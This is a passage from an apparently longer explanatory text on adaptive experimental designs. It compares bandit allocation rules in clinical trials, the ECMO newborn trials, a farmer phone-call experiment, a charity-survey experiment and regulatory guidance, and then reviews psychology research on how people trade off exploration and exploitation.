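In their first example, a standard treatment works for 30 percent of patients and a new one for 50 percent. The trial has 148 patients, enough to give equal randomisation a *power* of about 80 percent. Power is the chance that the final statistical test will show the new treatment is better when it is. When the new treatment is no better, the test is supposed to show a benefit at most 5 percent of the time.

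| Design | Patients on the better treatment | Expected successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| Upper confidence bound | 72% | 66.0 | 80% |
| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Whittle index | 88% | 70.7 | 28% |

Giving everyone the better treatment would produce 74 successes. The Gittins design comes within four of that and produces 11 more successes than equal randomisation. But it gives the standard treatment to only about 19 patients, too few to measure that treatment's success rate well. The version of Thompson sampling in the table keeps its statistical power because it starts close to an equal split and shifts patients slowly.

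The Gittins design also exaggerates the benefit of the new treatment. Observed success rates are biased downward, as is usual with adaptive data, and the bias is larger for the treatment with fewer patients. The standard treatment's observed success rate averages 23 percent instead of the true 30, while the new treatment's is almost exactly right. The apparent benefit is therefore 27 percentage points instead of 20.

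Despite its low power, the Gittins design rarely settled on the wrong treatment. It stopped using the new treatment, which was the better one, in only 0.35 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for the greedy design. After equal randomisation, the standard treatment would have the higher observed success rate about 0.5 percent of the time. A doctor could therefore trust the Gittins design about as much as equal randomisation for choosing a treatment, but not for producing evidence to convince a regulator.

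With more treatments, adapting can improve both outcomes and power. Villar and colleagues simulated a trial with 423 patients, a standard treatment and three new ones, only one of them better than the standard. Thompson sampling raised expected successes from 148 to 172 and power from 81 to 88 percent. It assigned more patients to the better treatment and fewer to the other two new ones, so there was more data for comparing the better treatment with the standard. The Gittins design had 198 expected successes but a power of only 43 percent.

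Their compromise, the *controlled Gittins* design, gives the standard treatment to one patient in four and uses the Gittins index to choose among the new treatments for the rest. It had 182 successes and a power of 93 percent, the highest of any design they tried. The design needs at least two new treatments for the index to choose between. For two-arm trials, they tried adding to each arm's score a random bonus that shrinks as evidence builds up. This restored power to between 76 and 79 percent, with about five fewer successes than the Gittins design.

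They also simulated a rare-disease trial with only 80 patients and four treatments with success rates of 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent. Even equal randomisation had a power of 30 percent, so there was less power to lose by adapting. Allocating patients by the Whittle index raised expected successes from 36 to about 43 but lowered power to 10 percent.

### Newborns and the ECMO trials

A real trial in 1985 had the same problem in an extreme form. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (ECMO) takes blood out of the body, adds oxygen to it and returns it. Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared ECMO with conventional treatment for newborns whose lungs were failing. They assigned treatments at random, but after each result they raised the odds of choosing a treatment if a baby had survived on it or died on the other one.

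The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The odds of being assigned ECMO were now three to one, and the next ten babies all received it and survived.

According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, the trial drew heavy criticism. A single baby provided all its evidence about conventional treatment. If the two treatments had been equally good and exactly one of the twelve babies was going to die, there would still have been a one in twelve chance that it was the baby given conventional treatment. Other babies had died on conventional treatment before the trial, but randomisation is meant to avoid relying on comparisons with earlier patients.

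Pearl O'Rourke led a second trial, at Boston Children's Hospital, published in 1989. Her team stopped assigning babies to conventional treatment after four babies on it had died. Six of the ten babies on conventional treatment survived, compared with 28 of 29 on ECMO. *Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both trials used adaptive designs and led to controversy over how the researchers had randomised the babies and obtained consent.

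British researchers ran a further randomised trial in the 1990s. A later review of four trials found that 77 percent of babies survived with ECMO and 44 percent with conventional treatment. The first trial had reached the right conclusion and given only one baby the worse treatment. But its result did not settle the question, and many more babies received conventional treatment in later trials. An adaptive design can protect the patients in a trial and still be bad for patients overall if other doctors don't believe the result.

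### Phone calls to farmers

The stakes are lower when the arms are ways of making a phone call. Precision Agriculture for Development (now PxD), a non-profit that gives farmers free advice by phone, wanted to find the best way to enrol rice farmers in Odisha, India, in its Ama Krushi service (PxD, *Adaptive Treatment Assignment of Outreach Enrollment Calls*). Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, designed an experiment to choose among six kinds of automated call.

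Their method, *exploration sampling*, starts from p, the current probability that an arm is the best. Thompson sampling would give each arm a share p of the next wave. Exploration sampling makes the share proportional to

p × (1 − p),

which prevents the leading arm from getting more than half. The effect is similar to that of top-two sampling, but there is no share for the experimenter to set. In a large wave, the same shares result from drawing arms by Thompson sampling and redrawing whenever an arm comes up twice in a row.

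The experiment began in June 2019 and used 10,000 phone numbers in 17 waves, most of which had 600 numbers. A call counted as a success if the farmer answered all five questions.

| Time of call | Text message beforehand | Number of calls | Success rate | Final probability of being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | None | 903 | 16.1% | 1% |
| 10 am | 1 hour | 3,931 | 19.3% | 75% |
| 10 am | 24 hours | 2,234 | 17.9% | 7% |
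| 6:30 pm | None | 366 | 14.5% | 1% |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour | 1,081 | 16.8% | 3% |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours | 1,485 | 18.0% | 13% |

Given these final probabilities, Thompson sampling would assign 75 percent of another wave to the leading call, while exploration sampling would assign 45 percent to that call and 27 percent to the second-ranked one.

Overall, 18.04 percent of calls succeeded. Kasy and Sautmann estimate from the success rates of the six types of call that 17.15 percent would have succeeded under an equal split, or 89 fewer completed calls. The adaptive design also made the comparison between the two leading types somewhat more precise, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points instead of about 1.35 under an equal split. The difference between them was only 1.3 points, so there was still a one in four chance that another type was better than the leading one.

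A single experiment can't show how often a method makes the right final choice, so Kasy and Sautmann also ran simulations based on three published experiments in development economics. With ten waves, exploration sampling picked the best arm in 99, 82 and 59 percent of simulations for the three experiments, compared with 98, 80 and 59 percent for Thompson sampling and 93, 75 and 53 percent for equal assignment. Most of the improvement over equal assignment therefore came from adapting assignment to earlier results, and limiting the leading arm's share added only a little.

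Their theoretical argument for exploration sampling was partly wrong. They had claimed that no method that ends up giving half the observations to the best arm could make simple regret fall at a faster exponential rate than exploration sampling does. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, found errors in the proof and constructed a counterexample.

The mistake concerns rare failures. Suppose an experiment has T waves and, with probability 1/T, a method assigns nearly everyone to the worst arm. Its shares still approach the right ones as T grows, but its chance of a wrong final choice can't fall faster than about 1/T, which is far slower than exponential. The limiting shares therefore don't determine how quickly simple regret falls.

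In *Correction regarding “Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice”* (2021), Kasy and Sautmann accepted the criticism and replaced the claim with one about how fast the posterior probability of the best arm approaches 1. They noted that the counterexample needs more than 10³⁴⁷ arms, although smaller counterexamples presumably exist. The correction doesn't affect the simulations or the results with farmers, but the case for exploration sampling now rests more on the simulations.

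GlobalDev, a research blog, describes a field experiment with the International Rescue Committee that offered refugees information, counselling or financial support. The design assigned more people to the arms that were doing well, while keeping enough in each arm to measure its effect precisely.

### Choosing charities for different people

In the farmer experiment, everyone would eventually get the same kind of call. Learning which option suits which person is harder, because an option that does badly on average may still be best for a small group. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, studied this problem with eight charities, some chosen because they divide opinion. They asked each participant about their background and politics, showed them one charity, and asked how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation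 to it, on a scale from −10 to 10.

In pilot simulations, standard bandit methods led to slightly worse final rules than equal randomisation. Athey and colleagues suspected that these methods were dropping charities too soon, so they designed one that drops them more slowly:

1. Draw 50 random samples from the data so far, and use each to fit a simple decision tree that recommends a charity for each kind of person.
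2. Show a new participant each charity with a probability based on how many of the 50 trees recommend it.
3. Keep every charity's probability above a minimum that falls slowly.
4. At the end, fit the final tree using only the four charities that the method favoured most.

The minimum probability is still about 8 percent per charity after 1,500 participants, so the method can reallocate only about 37 percent of the total.

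The main experiment took place in December 2021. About 1,560 people took part in the learning phase, in ten batches, and their average rating was 3.4. Equal randomisation would have averaged about 1.9, but that estimate has a standard error of 0.8. About 1,500 more people then tested the final rule, which had an estimated average rating of 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single choice.

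Nearly all of this gain came from the 437 people in the test to whom the rule recommended the National Rifle Association. Their expected rating was 4.3 points higher than with Greenpeace. For the 461 people to whom it recommended Black Lives Matter, there was no clear difference. For the 125 to whom it recommended Planned Parenthood, Greenpeace would have been better by about 2.1 points, so the rule made a worse choice for this group even though it clearly improved the average.

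Running each design many times on real participants would have cost too much, so the comparison of methods comes from simulations. The table shows results from one set of simulations, based on the second pilot, which had nine charities.

| Method | Average rating under the final rule | Average loss per person during the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 5.96 | 5.25 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.94 | 3.95 |
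| Exploration sampling | 5.96 | 4.10 |
| Top-two sampling | 5.96 | 4.09 |
| The new method | 6.03 | 4.16 |

Thompson sampling reduced the loss during the experiment by a quarter and made the final rule only 0.4 percent worse. The new method reduced the loss by a fifth and improved the final rule by about 1 percent. Part of that improvement may come from leaving out half the charities in the last step, which changes the analysis rather than how the experiment assigns people.

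The two aims did conflict here, but only very slightly and not consistently. In later simulations based on the main experiment, Thompson sampling sometimes led to a better final rule than equal randomisation. The two methods designed for the final choice, exploration sampling and top-two sampling, had no clear advantage over equal randomisation, although exploration sampling had done well in Kasy and Sautmann's simulations. One likely reason is that their simulations had a single arm that was best for everyone.

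### Should trials favour the treatment that is doing better?

The main argument for adapting is a doctor's duty to the patient being treated. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, the statistician Donald Berry grants that choosing a treatment at random may be reasonable for the first few patients, when nobody knows which is better. As results come in, some treatments start to look worse. Berry was surprised to learn that researchers kept randomising patients to them and avoided the dilemma by not looking at the results, which he considers unethical in itself.

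The main argument on the other side is that most of the people who will benefit from a trial are not in it. In the simulated trial with 148 patients, the Gittins design had 11 more successes than equal randomisation, but its power was lower by about 45 percentage points. Suppose that doctors adopt the new treatment only if the test finds it better. Each later patient then loses an average of

0.445 × 0.2 = 0.089 successes,

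and the gain within the trial is gone after about 124 later patients. For a common disease, equal randomisation is clearly better under this assumption. If doctors would instead adopt whichever treatment the trial favoured, the Gittins design would lose almost nothing later. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what evidence should be enough to change medical practice.

*A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* argues that patients in the trial should have priority when a disease is rare, since they may be a large share of everyone who has it. The best size of a trial likewise depended on the number of later patients.

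A more practical objection is that patients can change over the course of a trial, for example because general care improves. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and both work for 30 percent of the first 100 patients and 50 percent of the next 100. The trial splits the first 100 equally, but one treatment happens to do better, so it gets 80 of the next 100. Its overall success rate is then about 42 percent, compared with 36 percent for the other. Comparing patients only within each period removes the false difference, but this works only if both treatments have enough patients in every period.

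The Gittins index also makes treatment assignments predictable, because it picks a definite treatment for the next patient. A doctor who knows the results so far can work out which treatment is next and could, even unconsciously, enrol healthier patients when it is the one they prefer. Random assignment protects against this, and adaptive designs that keep some randomness give partial protection.

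Adapting also requires results to arrive before the next decision. If 10 patients join a trial each month and each outcome takes six months to observe, 60 patients will have started treatment before the first result arrives. Villar and colleagues conclude that their index designs suit only a small number of trials, such as those with quick outcomes or slow recruitment.

The final analysis is also harder. In their two-arm simulations, Thompson sampling had a false-positive rate of 6.6 percent under an ordinary test designed to allow 5 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a correction by Hadad and colleagues that accounts for how likely each person was to receive the treatment they got. In its basic form, a result that had a 10 percent chance of being observed counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be observed. The method requires these probabilities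 to be known and above zero, so it can't correct data from a rule like the Gittins index. Very small probabilities also make the estimates unstable, which is another reason to set a minimum like the one in the charity experiment.

*Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that researchers remain reluctant to use bandit methods in trials because of concerns about power, analysis and regulatory approval. It proposes making the last phase before approval purely exploratory, with no attempt to favour the better treatment.

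### What regulators ask for

Regulators accept adaptive trials in principle, but the term covers much more than bandit policies. A trial is also adaptive if it can stop early, change its size or drop a dose. ICH, the body that coordinates standards among drug regulators, covers all of these in its draft guideline E20, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The guideline also covers changes in how a trial assigns patients, including the difficulty that trends over time cause.

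The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) as a draft for comment in September 2025, and its recommendations are not binding. *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, from the European regulator (EMA), describes the scope as changes that researchers specify in advance and base on an interim analysis. A sponsor therefore can't decide partway through a trial to favour a treatment because early results look good. The British regulator (MHRA) lists five principles in the draft, including limiting the chance of a wrong conclusion, estimating effects reliably and protecting the integrity of the trial. The Gittins design in the simulations would have trouble with the first two.

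Drug companies and their contractors have welcomed the idea of a common standard but dispute some details. According to RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20*, one respondent argues that many of the draft's considerations apply equally to trials that don't adapt. ACRO, an industry group, says the lack of an international guideline had held back new designs.

In January 2026 the FDA also issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which many adaptive trials use. The FDA considers these methods especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, companies should define success in advance, justify their priors, especially when these draw on outside data, and show how the design would perform, often by simulating it before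 the first patient enrols.

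## How do people handle the two tasks?

In trials and field experiments, the researchers decide which policy to follow. Psychologists instead let people choose for themselves and vary whether observations come with payoffs.

### Looking before one choice that counts

*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) describes three versions of an experiment with two buttons on a screen, each paying amounts drawn from its own unknown distribution.

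- *Sampling:* people press the buttons as often as they like without pay, then choose one for a single real payoff. This is the offline setting.
- *Partial feedback:* every press pays, and people see only the result of the button they pressed. This is the online setting.
- *Full feedback:* every press pays, but people also see what the other button would have paid, so they have no need to explore.

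Sampling takes only time and effort, yet people stop early. Hertwig and Erev report typical medians of 11 to 19 samples per problem. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled about 40,000 choices made after free sampling and found a median of 20 samples. The median was 14 when one button always paid the same amount and 22 when both were risky. In 36 percent of cases, people stopped before they had seen every possible outcome.

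Suppose one button pays $32 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while the other always pays $3. Someone who tries each button seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing the $32. In a 2004 experiment by Hertwig and others, 20 percent of people chose the risky button after sampling, compared with 48 percent of people who had read a description of the odds. When the risky button paid $4 with probability 0.8, the figures were 88 and 36 percent. In both cases, the rare outcome (winning $32 in the first, getting nothing in the second) had less influence on people who had learned by sampling.

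This gap between experience and description averaged 10 percentage points with free sampling and 21 points with partial feedback. But most of the partial-feedback problems included a safe option, which makes the gap larger. Among problems with a safe option, Wulff and colleagues found gaps of 20 points with free sampling and 23 with partial feedback, so it made little difference whether observations carried payoffs. Hertwig and Erev add that rare outcomes have too little influence even after a hundred rounds of full feedback, so the trade-off between exploring and earning can't be the main cause.

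Whether 20 samples are too few depends on the stakes, how much people value their time and what they expected beforehand. There is some evidence that people take more samples when information is worth more. Wulff and colleagues list a study in which people took 33 samples instead of 11 when payoffs were ten times as large, and another in which people took 34 instead of 23 when they were concerned with long-run results. In the pooled data, however, paying people according to their choices had no clear effect on how many samples they took.

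### The same people with and without payoffs

*Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026) compared the two settings more directly. Each person drew shapes from two bags. In each bag, about two thirds of the shapes were mainly one colour, blue or orange, and the rest were mainly the other. Both bags could have the same main colour. A game lasted 8 to 20 draws, and people didn't know when it would end.

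In the online task, people drew shapes from bags and earned more for shapes of a target colour. They gradually settled on the bag that seemed to match the target and showed no preference for the bag they knew less about.

In one offline task, people earned nothing for their draws and were paid for naming a bag's main colour at the end. The best policy was to draw from the bag whose main colour was less certain. People favoured that bag except at the start, when they tended to draw several times from one bag and then several times from the other. They seemed to want to be fairly confident about one bag before turning to the next.

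A third task, with 31 people, was closer to the laboratory's problem. People knew the target colour from the start but were paid only for identifying a bag of that colour at the end. They again preferred the less certain bag, but they also drew more often from the bag that matched the target, even though this earned them nothing. The typical person chose the matching bag 62.5 percent of the time at the last draw and 93.8 percent of the time for the final answer. People therefore explore differently when observations carry no payoff, but they don't entirely stop seeking the better option.

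*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* also studied exploration with no reward until a later test. The best strategy was to look wherever the next card would be most informative, but people sometimes avoided uncertainty instead.

### Observe or bet

In an *observe-or-bet* task, one of two lights comes on in each round. People can either watch to see which one it is or bet on one without seeing the result, so each round offers either information or a payoff. Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards introduced the task in 1966. Their version had 1,000 rounds, and people won or lost 5 cents on each bet. One light came on in 60 percent of rounds for some people and 70 percent for others.

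Like a play of the safe arm, a bet gives no information. Once betting is the best choice, it remains the best choice, so all the observations should come first. Suppose someone knows that one light comes on 70 percent of the time but not which one. If they start betting once one light has come on a fixed number of times more than the other, the best number is eight. Reaching that lead takes about 20 observations on average, and betting on the leading light from then on earns about $19.56 in total.

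Tversky and Edwards found that people observed about ten times as often as they should have, and spread their observations over the whole experiment. Many also split their bets between the lights, roughly in proportion to how often each had come on, which can be the most expensive of these mistakes. Someone who observed 200 times and then always bet on the more common light would still earn about $16. If they split their bets 70:30, they would win only 58 percent of them and earn about $6.40.

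Observing again later makes sense if the odds can change. Navarro and Newell (2014) tested this in *Information versus reward in a changing world*. Each of 108 people played five games of 50 rounds, some with fixed odds, while others were told that the odds would occasionally change. With fixed odds, people observed more in the first ten rounds and less afterwards, as they should, but they kept observing. A Bayesian model fitted to their choices implied that they expected a change in 3.5 percent of rounds. In the changing games, the implied rate was 7.5 percent, although the true rate was 1.6 percent.

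Navarro and Newell argue that this caution is reasonable because missing a change is worse than checking for one unnecessarily. In their example, a policy that assumed fixed odds scored 29 points when the odds were fixed and −11 when they changed, while a policy that allowed for changes scored 21 and 15, respectively. But the fitted rates don't prove that people expected changes, because forgetting also makes old observations count for less.

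In 2016, Navarro, Newell and Christin Schulze compared four models of the task. In the simple model that fitted best, people keep a running tally of the evidence, which fades over time, and bet once the tally passes a threshold that falls towards the end of the game. With repeated play, people also came close to observing the best amount.

Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik (2024), in *To observe or to bet?*, gave a 12-round version to 60 adults and 75 children aged five to seven. In each round, one of two doors hid a coin. If the better door has the coin 75 percent of the time, betting every round without observing wins 6 coins on average. Observing once and then betting 11 times wins 6.9, and any further observation lowers the total.

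| Chance that the better door has the coin | Best number of observations | Adults' average | Children's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| 75% | 1 | 1.70 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.35 | 2.80 |

The adults in that group averaged 1.15 observations, which is close to optimal, but eight of the 20 never observed, which cost them an expected five coins each. The other twelve averaged about 1.9 observations.

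### When more choices remain

Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced the Horizon task in 2014 to test whether people explore more when they have longer to use what they learn. People play short games with two slot machines. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, each machine's payoffs have a standard deviation of 8 points, and the experimenter dictates the first four plays. The player then has either one free choice or six.

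In some games, the dictated plays give one result from one machine and three from the other. This helps separate the effects of payoff and uncertainty, which is hard to do when people choose freely because they soon know most about the machine they like best.

If the player starts with almost no idea of the averages, s is 8 for the machine played once and 4.6 for the machine played three times. With one free choice, the online knowledge gradient rule picks the machine with the higher average. With six, R is 5 at the first choice, and the rule picks the less-known machine unless its average is more than about 3.9 points lower.

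People's choices shift in this direction. In *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration*, participants were more likely to choose the less-known machine on the first of six free choices than when they had only one. Researchers call this *directed exploration*.

Choices also became less predictable when six choices were left, a change called *random exploration*. The knowledge gradient doesn't explain this. When people have seen each machine twice, ν is the same for both, so the rule always picks the higher average, however many choices remain. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that random choice can still perform close to optimally if the amount of randomness is right.

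Directed and random exploration seem to be partly separate. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random*, reports that magnetic stimulation of this region affected only directed exploration. *Strategies for exploration in the domain of losses* found that people used both kinds when trying to avoid losses, and that they generally preferred the more uncertain option.

In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025), 175 people completed the Horizon task twice, six weeks apart. The horizon affected choices of the less-known machine in both sessions, with estimates of 0.81 and 1.18 on the model's scale, where zero means no effect. Its effect on how closely choices followed the average payoffs was 0.74 in the first session but −0.07 in the second. The evidence that people seek information when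 they can use it is therefore stronger than the evidence that they choose more randomly.

### Does the knowledge gradient describe people?

Shunan Zhang and Angela Yu (2013) compared several policies with the choices of 451 people. Each person played 20 games of 15 rounds, choosing in each round among four arms that gave either a success or a failure. The policies included the optimal policy, a greedy policy with occasional random choices, and the rule of staying after a success and switching after a failure. The online knowledge gradient, combined with Bayesian learning that gradually discounts old results, described people's choices best.

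This doesn't show that people calculate ν, because different policies often lead to the same choices. For example, when all four arms start with α = β = 2, the knowledge gradient, the greedy policy and the stay-or-switch rule all repeat the first arm on the second play if it succeeded and try another if it failed.

The policies differ after two successes and a failure on the same arm, when its estimated mean is 0.571 and that of the untried arms is 0.5. The greedy policy stays with the arm, while the stay-or-switch rule leaves it. The knowledge gradient leaves if more than five rounds remain and stays if fewer than five do. Choices like these best distinguish the policies, but they can't rule out that people simply tend to try new things early in a game.

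Models that don't include the value of information can also predict choices well. Hertwig and Erev describe a competition to predict choices in the sampling and partial-feedback tasks. In the leading models, people recall about five past results from each option and tend to choose the option with the better recalled results.

People don't always seek information. Witte and colleagues also used a task with four arms whose average payoffs kept changing, and found that people tended to avoid the more uncertain arms. Individual differences in directed exploration were also unstable between sessions. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, their consistency was 0.30 in the Horizon task and about 0.51 in the two other tasks. A person's score in the Horizon task only weakly predicted their scores in the others, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.17.
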